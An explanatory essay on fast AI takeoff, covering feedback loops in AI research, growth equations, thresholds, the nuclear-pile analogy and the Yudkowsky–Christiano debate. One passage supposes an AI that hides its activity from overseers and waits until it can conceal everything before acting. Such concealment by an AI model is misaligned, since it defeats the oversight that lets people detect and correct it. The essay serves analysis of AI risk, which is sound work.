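# Fast takeoff in artificial intelligence as a tipping point: the argument, the warning signs and contingency planning

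## What is a fast takeoff, and in what sense would it be a tipping point?

A fast takeoff is a possible period of months or less in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them. AI systems can do a growing part of the research and engineering needed to build better AI, and better systems can do more of it. If this feedback loop is strong enough, progress that would otherwise take years could happen in months.

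A weak version of the loop already exists. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI research automation, which means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that improves AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading companies use their own best models to help build better ones, often before releasing those models to the public. Some observers see this as the early stages of runaway self-improvement, while others see another software tool like the spreadsheet, which made office work faster without setting off a runaway process.

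### Good's argument

The case for a runaway dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a statistician and early computer scientist, made it in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Spelled out, his argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
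3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it could design something better than itself.
4. Its successor would be a better designer still, and could do the same again.
5. *Assumed:* each designer keeps finding improvements that are large enough, and finds them soon enough, for the process to speed up and not peter out.
6. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

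*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good left step 4 implicit. That step follows readily enough from the ones before it, but step 5 does not follow from them or from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Good asserted, without argument, that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote that word and reject it. Ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Part of the loop may also have to wait for something that cleverer machines cannot speed up, such as computing power or data. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor manages a 5% improvement, and the next 2.5%, with the gain halving each time. Every machine is a better designer than the last, as Good said, but even if the series continued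 for ever, no machine would be more than about 21% better than the first. The loop's speed also matters. Ord calls the time between an improved system and its improved successor the generation time. A loop with a generation time of two years will not produce a fast takeoff unless each generation brings enormous gains or the generations get shorter.

In a passage quoted at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a later essay on superhuman intelligence, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, but it wasn't. That error doesn't affect his argument, which is about what would happen once the machine exists, but it is a reason to be cautious about the dates people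 attach to the argument.

Many writers now call Good's process recursive self-improvement, but Cunningham and colleagues found that authors use the term differently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost everything since the first tools. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

### How fast is fast?

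In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially exceeds people in virtually every domain. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A six-month takeoff is moderate on this scale, but it would leave a legislature little time to pass a law, so for planning purposes "months or less" is the more useful cut-off for a fast takeoff.

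Bostrom also described a "crossover", the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. This point might matter because the feedback grows stronger as the machines' share of the research grows. If AI supplies a tenth of the research effort, doubling its productivity raises total effort by 10%. If it supplies nine tenths, the same doubling raises total effort by 90%. (This assumes that human and machine effort simply add up, which is generous.) The feedback strengthens gradually, with no jump at the halfway mark.

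Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different measure in 2018, based on growth in the world economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate, sets out his test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the current rate. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* cites Christiano's own comparison to an Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster.

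A takeoff can be fast when measured by elapsed time but slow when measured by economic growth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers then checked and revised, attributes the divergence to gains that stay inside laboratories. If a company built an AI as good as its human researchers in January, had something far beyond them by June, and sold none of it, the takeoff would be over by June in terms of AI capability. World output would not move until the company put the system to use, which makes output growth a late signal. Alternatively, AI systems short of human level could double the economy over four years, and a leap from human level to far beyond it could then take three months. That takeoff would be fast by elapsed time but slow by Christiano's test.

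Sarma and colleagues therefore separate takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which those capabilities change the economy. This distinction removes much of the confusion in the older debate.

A more recent definition neither starts from human-level AI nor refers to the economy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. Three years of progress in three months, for example, would be a twelvefold speed-up. This definition doesn't require defining superintelligence, but it does require an estimate of how long the same progress would otherwise have taken. Chan and colleagues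 acknowledge that more work is needed to turn it into a precise measurement.

The term "intelligence explosion" does not mean the same thing in all of these papers. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. That is a property of certain equations, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects it to happen in reality. Ruling out an explosion in this mathematical sense therefore does not rule out years of progress fitting into a few months.

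### Smooth or sudden

Speed is also distinct from continuity. *Takeoff* notes that writers often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably, though all four combinations of speed and continuity are possible. Progress is fast and continuous if an ability improves by 1% every day, which follows a smooth curve and multiplies the ability almost 38 times in a year. Progress is slow and discontinuous if an ability barely changes for ten years except for one overnight jump. Small, steady annual gains are slow and continuous, and a steep curve with jumps is fast and discontinuous.

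What counts as a jump depends on what one expected. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress one advance delivers at once, compared with an extrapolation of the earlier trend, and acknowledges that choosing the extrapolation takes judgment. When growth starts to accelerate, someone who extrapolated a constant growth rate will see a sharp break, while someone who fitted an accelerating curve from the outset will see the earlier trend continuing. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* takes the second approach. It calls progress discontinuous only if AI switches to a new mode of growth, with a step in capability or in its rate of change, but counts a single, very steep mode of growth as enough for a fast takeoff.

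The distinction affects how much warning there would be. Smooth progress gives early signs, because AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically. This is the core of the gradualist position as Sarma and colleagues describe it. But early signs are useful only if there is time to act on them, and smooth progress can still be fast enough to leave very little.

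### What the curves measure

AI developers use computing power mainly for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs it. Efficiency gains in the two affect the feedback loop differently. If training takes less computing power, the same chips can produce a more capable system, whereas if inference takes less, they can run more copies of the system a company already has, which is rather like hiring more researchers.

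Algorithmic efficiency, the usual term for savings in training, measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and it doubles when that need halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the simple example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better methods had cut the training needed to match it on a basic test of text prediction by a factor of 700, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. The researchers add that a fuller account would also have to consider what models can do in practice, and that some improvements help large models much more than small ones.

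Most discussion of capability itself uses two scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one number. Time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. A time horizon of four hours at 50% means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the system itself may finish them in minutes. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calculations but warn that both scores have flaws.

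### Three thresholds

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedback carries it into a different state with no further push from outside. A microphone too close to a loudspeaker is a familiar example. The microphone picks up a faint sound, the amplifier boosts it, and the loudspeaker plays it back into the microphone. At low volume, each trip around this loop might return the sound at nine tenths of its previous strength, so that about a third of it is left after ten trips. If the volume is turned up slightly and each trip returns eleven tenths, the sound is more than two and a half times as strong after ten trips, and it soon grows into a howl without any new sound in the room.

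The howl stops growing when the amplifier reaches its limit, and anyone can end it by pulling the plug. It also builds up in steps. Ord, who uses the same example, calculates that with the microphone and loudspeaker 30 metres apart, each step would last about a tenth of a second, while one pass through an AI feedback loop could take months or years.

Unlike a howl, a tipping point in AI requires more than growth. AI capabilities are already growing, partly because companies keep adding staff and chips. The threshold is the point at which progress would keep speeding up even if those inputs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it is the only event in a fast takeoff that is a tipping point in the strict sense. AI would still need electricity, chips and data centres after that point, but progress could keep speeding up without more of them.

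Complete automation of AI research does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because new ideas could still get harder to find even if machines did all the work. The acceleration may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which the loop sustains itself until it hits a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an intelligence explosion from better software alone. It is not sufficient, because a pace of progress that took twenty years to double would also qualify.

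"Tipping point" can also mean the arrival of a decisive capability, an AI system that can overturn the existing balance between states, between companies, or between people and machines. Chan and colleagues give the example of a state that turns a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. This kind of tipping point is a level of ability, and the feedback loop is only one way to reach it. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman at narrow subjects such as hacking long before it does so in general. Ordinary progress, with more chips and researchers, might reach that level while the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

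The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer change the outcome. Its date depends on human institutions as much as on AI. Suppose that acceleration becomes self-sustaining on 1 January, that a decisive capability follows six months later, and that the one safeguard against it takes two years to put in place. Work on the safeguard would have to start eighteen months before the acceleration does, so waiting for the acceleration as a signal would be too late. But if governments have prepared a way to halt the relevant work in data centres within days, the point of no return may come well after the acceleration becomes self-sustaining, or never.

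So the three can happen in almost any order, and an observer may not know which have already happened. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside them. The public would then learn of the feedback and the decisive capability at the same time.

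## How does the feedback loop work, and how fast could it go?

The speed of the feedback loop depends on how much research capacity each improvement adds and how much further improvement that capacity produces before good ideas become scarce.

### The size of an AI workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers one company's chips could replace if AI systems did research as well as human experts and cost about as much to run as current models. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one day of a researcher's work.

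10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 500,000 = 20,000,000

That makes 20 million researchers. A day's research might need ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so the range is 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

This calculation assumes the company uses all its capacity for running models itself and leaves none for customers. If expert-level systems needed a hundred times as much computing for a day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000, still far more than any AI company's research staff. Headcount may also be the wrong measure. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, in which case a company would gain more by making its systems cleverer than by running more copies.

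The workforce could also grow without any new chips. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall, and better software explains a substantial part. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

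### The growth equation

A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, researchers have needed more and more labour to sustain the same rate of improvement, because they found the easier ideas first. The economist Charles Jones built this effect into a model of innovation in 1995, and most recent work on the AI feedback loop borrows from it. Chan and colleagues use this version:

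dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, for instance its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is the effective amount of research labour, human or machine. The equation leaves out any limits from computing power or data.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of research changes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If it is below 1, the pace less than doubles because researchers duplicate each other's work or struggle to divide it up.

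The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, every doubling of A halves the growth rate. To keep A growing at a steady rate, a company has to expand its workforce fast enough for E^λ to grow as fast as A^β. Each doubling of the workforce then produces λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. If r is 0.5, the workforce must double twice for A to double once, while if r is 2, one doubling of the workforce is enough for A to double twice.

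Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers in the field has grown, which would put r above 1.

As long as people do the research, E grows only when companies hire. Once AI does all the research, E grows with A. For savings in inference this is simple arithmetic, because halving the cost of a copy doubles the number of copies. For savings in training, which yield a more capable system instead, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Either way they write E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

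growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress speeds up by itself. If the two are equal, A grows at a steady percentage rate. If λ is smaller, progress continues but slows down. The threshold is therefore λ > β, or r > 1. Put another way, a doubling of A doubles the workforce, and the doubled workforce can sustain r further doublings.

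This resembles an epidemic, which grows when each patient infects more than one other person. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the comparison explicit with a "reproduction number" for AI research, which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the simple equation above, this number equals r. Burtsev emphasises that extra money, chips and staff can make progress much faster without changing it. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that AI has crossed the threshold of 1. AI could also cross it while progress still looks slow, because a loop only just above 1 takes a long time to stand out from ordinary growth.

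Human history offers a precedent for growth of this kind. Larger populations had more ideas, which led to technology that could feed more people. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. A population that followed this rule exactly would become infinite at a finite date, but population growth slowed in the second half of the twentieth century.

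### Nine doublings

How much acceleration would a given r produce? Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of another team's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. These values make r about 1.4, though the uncertainty is large. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements are raising training efficiency. (The nine months in the GPT-2 example covered only a basic test of text prediction.)

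When A doubles, so does the workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^1.40, or about 2.6. But ideas also become harder to find, which divides that speed by 2^1.01, or about 2. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with λ = 0.81, which makes r about 0.8, and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. This case is an illustration and does not come from Chan and colleagues.

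| Doubling of A | Months, with λ = 1.40 | Months, with λ = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| All nine together | about 17 | about 75 |

Nine doublings make A 512 times larger. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take a little over 40 months. In the accelerating case, the early doublings take most of the time. The last five together take less than five months, compared with almost two years at the original pace, and by the end, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the decelerating case, software still improves 512-fold, but it takes more than six years.

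A λ of 1.40 is strange because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve, whereas in Jones's model λ is at most 1. If λ were capped at 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and the acceleration would disappear. The estimate of λ may be high because computing power grew alongside the research workforce in the historical data, so the estimated effect of adding researchers may include gains that came from chips. But r could be right even if λ and β are individually wrong. With λ = 1 and β = 0.72, r is still about 1.4, and nine doublings take about 21 months. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply.

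Both columns also start at today's pace, which assumes that handing AI research to millions of machines would bring no immediate benefit. Taken literally, the growth equation implies that a thousandfold increase in research labour would multiply the speed of progress by about 270 if λ is 0.81, and by about 16,000 if it is 1.40. The second figure is absurd, which shows that the equation is unreliable at such extremes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked such models against growth of only a few per cent a year, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence however many researchers are available. Companies would also automate their research in stages, which would spread out any jump in speed.

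Even if full automation made research only ten times faster at the outset, the decelerating case would take seven and a half months instead of 75. Ord similarly points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of ordinary progress every year. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software intelligence explosion, but a large enough one-off jump could also fit years of progress into months. A fast takeoff might therefore happen with r below 1, without crossing the tipping point.

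### The nuclear pile

The best-known comparison for the threshold comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) retells how Enrico Fermi's team produced the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction under the stands of a Chicago sports ground on 2 December 1942.

The team had stacked uranium and graphite in layers. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The reaction depends on k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, the team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps. After each early step, the radiation rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would keep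 climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time it had risen about 16,000-fold.

At that point k was 1.0006. If it had been 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off as before. A tiny change in the pile completely changed the outcome, and someone who had watched only the first 56 layers would have had no reason to expect it. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* clarifies that the comparison concerns this switch from an inert pile to a reactive one, not the huge jump in explosive power from conventional bombs to atomic ones.

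Feedback also matters below the threshold. In a pile with k at 0.9, each neutron from outside starts a chain that dies out after about ten neutrons, counting the first. With k at 0.99, the chain dies out after about a hundred. Similarly, AI research with r below 1 could get much more out of each human contribution but would still need those contributions to keep accelerating.

The comparison is misleading about how sudden the change would be. With k at 1.0006, the reaction needed about 1,150 generations to double. It could double in two minutes because each generation took about a tenth of a second on average. If an AI feedback loop gained 0.06% per generation and each generation took a month, the same doubling would take 96 years. The pile's threshold was so sharp because its generations were so short. An AI loop would have to be well above its threshold, or very fast, to produce a change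 as sudden.

The tenth of a second was an average, because most neutrons (the "prompt" ones) emerge at once but a small share emerge later, as the products of the split atoms decay. When k is only just above 1, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so the delay slows its growth. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to a book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, says k can exceed 1 by about 0.65% before this changes. Beyond that, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and it grows far too fast for anyone to push a rod back in. AI research might have a comparable second threshold. The loop's speed is currently limited by training runs, which can take three months or more. If companies found a way to make large improvements without waiting for a full run, for instance by upgrading the same model repeatedly after its main training, progress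 could become much faster with no change in r.

Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because a pile repeats the same reaction, whereas each improvement to a piece of software has to be a new one. Another difference is that the bricks and rods set the strength of the pile's feedback, and a rise in the number of neutrons did not change k. In AI research, progress itself can raise r by letting machines take over more of the work, or lower it by using up the good ideas. Fermi could also calculate in advance where the threshold was, but nobody has a theory of AI that would allow a similar calculation.

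### Several loops at once

The growth equation describes a loop that runs entirely on software, with machines doing all the research. Real AI development has more parts, and people still do some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more general method. It works whether automation is partial or complete, as long as software is the only thing that builds up and the supply of chips and data stays fixed. The method uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

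Their basic model has two loops. One runs directly from algorithmic efficiency to the discovery of new improvements, and is weak or negative when good ideas are running out. The other, which they call the core feedback loop, runs from algorithmic efficiency to AI capabilities and from there to new improvements. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to find its strength, then add the strengths together. If the total exceeds 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

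Suppose that 1% more efficiency makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capability speeds up the discovery of improvements by 0.9%. The core loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the direct loop adds 0.1, the total is 0.82 and the acceleration does not sustain itself. If AI systems became twice as useful to researchers, raising the 0.9 to 1.8, the core loop would double to 1.44 and the total would be 1.54, above the threshold of 1. If any link in the core loop had an elasticity of zero, the strength of that loop would also be zero.

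Chan and colleagues' example fits the same scheme. The direct loop has a strength of 1 − β, or −0.01, and the loop through AI labour has a strength of λ, or 1.40. Their total, 1.39, is also the exponent p = 1 + λ − β when the growth equation takes the form dA/dt = cA^p. (Ord writes this exponent as r, but it is not the same as λ/β.) The condition p > 1 is equivalent to λ > β, so the two methods give the same threshold.

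Only capabilities that help with AI research count towards the core loop. AI systems could pass the threshold by getting better at optimising algorithms, while improving much more slowly at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a real possibility, partly because optimising an algorithm gives quick, clear feedback on whether a change has worked.

The loops can also run between companies. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at its rival, through published research, poached staff or shared tools. Neither company's own loop can sustain itself, because 0.7 is below the threshold of 1. But because the effects are the same in both directions, they can be added, and the total of 1.1 puts the pair above the threshold. Burtsev shows that this can happen with any number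 of companies, so a regulator who checked each one separately could find no self-sustaining loop.

Money and chips create another set of feedback loops. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips to train, run and test better AI. This is plainly happening already within individual companies. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these economic loops together with technological ones, in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the combined loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues explain that, because chips and data now accumulate alongside software, the right test uses a matrix rather than a sum of the loops. The matrix is a table showing how strongly each of these stocks speeds up the growth of itself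 and the others. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the combined feedback, exceeds 1. In one simple simulation, with software research fully automated and 5% of the work automated in other sectors, growth goes to infinity within six years. That date is not a forecast, but the simulation shows that little automation outside software may be necessary.

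These wider loops are slower because someone has to build the factories and data centres. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests they may take five to twenty years to produce drastic change, compared with a few months for the software loop. The wider loops could push the combined feedback above the threshold even if the software loop were too weak to cross it alone. That would be a tipping point in the strict sense, but it probably wouldn't lead to a fast takeoff.

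### Generation time and growth to infinity

In the accelerating case above, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an endless series of them would take only about 19 months. This is singular growth, in which A would become infinite at the end of that time. The twentieth doubling would take less than a day, and the thirtieth just over an hour.

Ord argues that equations like this one exaggerate how easily singular growth can arise. They treat feedback as continuous, as though every improvement instantly helped to produce the next. But an improved system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can contribute, and the time this takes is called the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, however small, only a finite number of generations can fit into any finite period. Each generation adds a finite amount, so larger gains per generation make growth faster, but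 A remains finite.

For singular growth, the generation time has to shrink fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and the fourth a quarter. These times shrink too slowly. A hundred generations take a little over five years, and the total keeps growing without limit as more are added. If each generation instead takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into two years. Ord shows that the gains can then be modest. Even adding the same fixed amount to A each generation would take it to infinity within those two years.

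Ord illustrates this with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AI systems took over the research behind that trend, running on the computers they were improving. The first doubling would take two years. The systems would then think twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months and the fourth three months.

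2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The model reaches infinite speed after four years, but it leaves out a great deal. Each doubling has needed more researchers and capital than the one before, new chips take time to manufacture, and physics limits how fast chips can get. The model still shows that the explosion comes from the shrinking time between doublings, since the relative improvement at each step stays the same.

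A minimum generation time would slow progress early on but need not prevent a fast takeoff later. Suppose that, in the accelerating case, the company can upgrade its AI workforce only once every three months. Between upgrades the workforce stays the same while ideas get harder to find, so nine doublings take about 25 months instead of 17. Growth never becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still accelerates, and by the ninth generation A is rising about fivefold in three months.

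Burtsev reaches a compatible result using a different argument. When research is very fast, the delay before an improvement feeds back limits growth, and each cycle can multiply an initial gain by at most the reproduction number. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement would take at least 23 months to double. With a one-month cycle, the minimum would be just under four months. Adding researchers would not lower either minimum, but a shorter cycle or stronger feedback would.

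The generation time also varies with the kind of improvement. Ord's examples range from seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A model that kept rewriting its own tools would probably soon run out of useful changes unless the model itself also improved.

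### How far it could go

Ord's preferred picture of an intelligence explosion has four phases, and nothing becomes infinite in any of them. At first, human researchers drive progress and A grows at a steady percentage rate. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls towards machine speed and the growth rate climbs, which is the phase that looks like an explosion. Eventually the generation time can fall no further, and growth settles at a new, much higher percentage rate. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off, so its whole path is an S-shaped curve with the explosion in the lower part.

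Several limits could set the ceiling, some lower than others. Ord distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from the lower limits of what silicon chips or neural networks could achieve. Training data could impose a still lower limit if it contains too little about some subject for any system to learn it well, and so could flaws in the AI system that starts the process. An explosion might therefore end well short of the most intelligent system that physics allows, and two explosions with different starting points might end at different levels.

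Software efficiency must have a ceiling, but it may be too high to make an explosion harmless. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* gives the example of a bullet, which is dangerous even though it has a maximum speed. If software could become 500 times more efficient before progress began to level off, there would be room for all nine doublings in the worked example. If only a fourfold improvement remained, the loop would run out after two doublings, before progress had accelerated much.

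Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden combined these considerations in a 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their model starts when AI can fully automate AI research. It has three main inputs: how much research initially speeds up, the returns to research effort, and how much further software can improve before it reaches its limits. Since nobody knows these values with confidence, they ran the model over wide ranges. They estimated a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would.

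These figures are informed guesses, and they depend on full automation happening. They also leave roughly a 40% chance of less than three years' worth of progress in one year. But three years of recent progress is a lot. In 2023 AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and the best systems now complete tasks that take hours or days.

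## Could capabilities jump without a feedback loop?

A fast takeoff might also happen without AI improving itself. An AI system could have nearly every ability that general intelligence requires and still be of limited use because it lacks one. If a company added the missing ability, the others would start to work together, and the system could become far more capable in a single step. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage that describes general intelligence as "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

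### Apes and the missing piece

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra engineering module that would explain the moon landings. Human brains are three or four times larger, are wired somewhat differently, and have a more developed prefrontal cortex. Our ancestors acquired these differences in small steps, yet humans can now do vastly more than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has at least one threshold, and that AI could probably cross one too.

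Nobody knows what the human threshold was. It might have been communication, the grasp of abstract ideas that makes communication valuable, or several abilities that each had to be good enough. Language may not play the same part for AI, because language models have had it from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that something may "click" once developers fix AI's weaknesses in long-term memory and continuous learning, which is the ability to keep learning from its work after training ends. They offer this tentatively, writing that "there are a dozen different factors that could serve as the 'missing piece'".

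Size alone is a poor guide to where the threshold lies. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate, using an unofficial figure for GPT-4, that language models grew about a thousandfold in four years. That equals five successive fourfold increases, none of which produced a gap in capability like the one between humans and apes.

The human case also involved a feedback loop, so it isn't a clean example of a jump without one. People ten thousand years ago had essentially modern brains but still used stone tools. Humans got from there to rockets because each generation passed on its knowledge and the next added to it, much like the loop Kremer found in population growth. The missing piece may have mattered mainly because it allowed that loop to start.

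### Christiano's reply

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so when many teams compete, one of them will build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already be transforming the economy and warfare. Investors would also have reason to fund the weaker AI. If some sum buys an AI that could take over the world, half that sum spent six months earlier would almost certainly have bought one that could radically change the world and earn enormous profits in the meantime.

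Chimpanzees, in his view, are "nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Evolution selected them for survival and reproduction. The traits evolution selects for change gradually, while other traits can shift very quickly. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so usefulness should rise more steadily. If general learning ability is so valuable, developers will accept high costs or slow systems to get it early, so the first AI to have it will be weak.

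Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay in 2021, after Yudkowsky had gone through it line by line. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would have nearly as much impact. He argued that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, added little to existing AI methods and still broke the trend in Go. The slightly worse AI might come only a month, or an hour, before the better one. Yudkowsky also disagreed about the comparison with apes. Evolution selected early humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could design nuclear plants. He took this as evidence that some small design changes bring very broad abilities, whatever the designer was aiming for.

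Christiano's argument is persuasive for abilities that customers pay for, because half-finished versions will sell. It is much less reassuring about abilities that nobody is trying to improve, which he says can change fast. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI learning to conceal what it is doing. If it could hide only 95% of its activity, it would have reason to wait until it could hide everything, and then act. Its behaviour might therefore change abruptly even though its skill at hiding grew smoothly.

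### Jumps in older technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' search for jumps in 38 technological trends. The researchers extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, and measured a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate it equalled. They called a jump large if it equalled more than a century of progress, and robust if, in their judgment, it fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

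Ten events met both tests. Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic example. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Other cases include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph, and a ceramic that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than any earlier material.

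The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is the closest match to a missing piece. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could already reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. But planes could not yet fly the 1,600 miles, so years of gradual improvement in their speed did not affect the record for crossing the ocean. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner.

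Intercontinental missiles followed a similar pattern in 1957, cutting the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. An unpowered missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was certain to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

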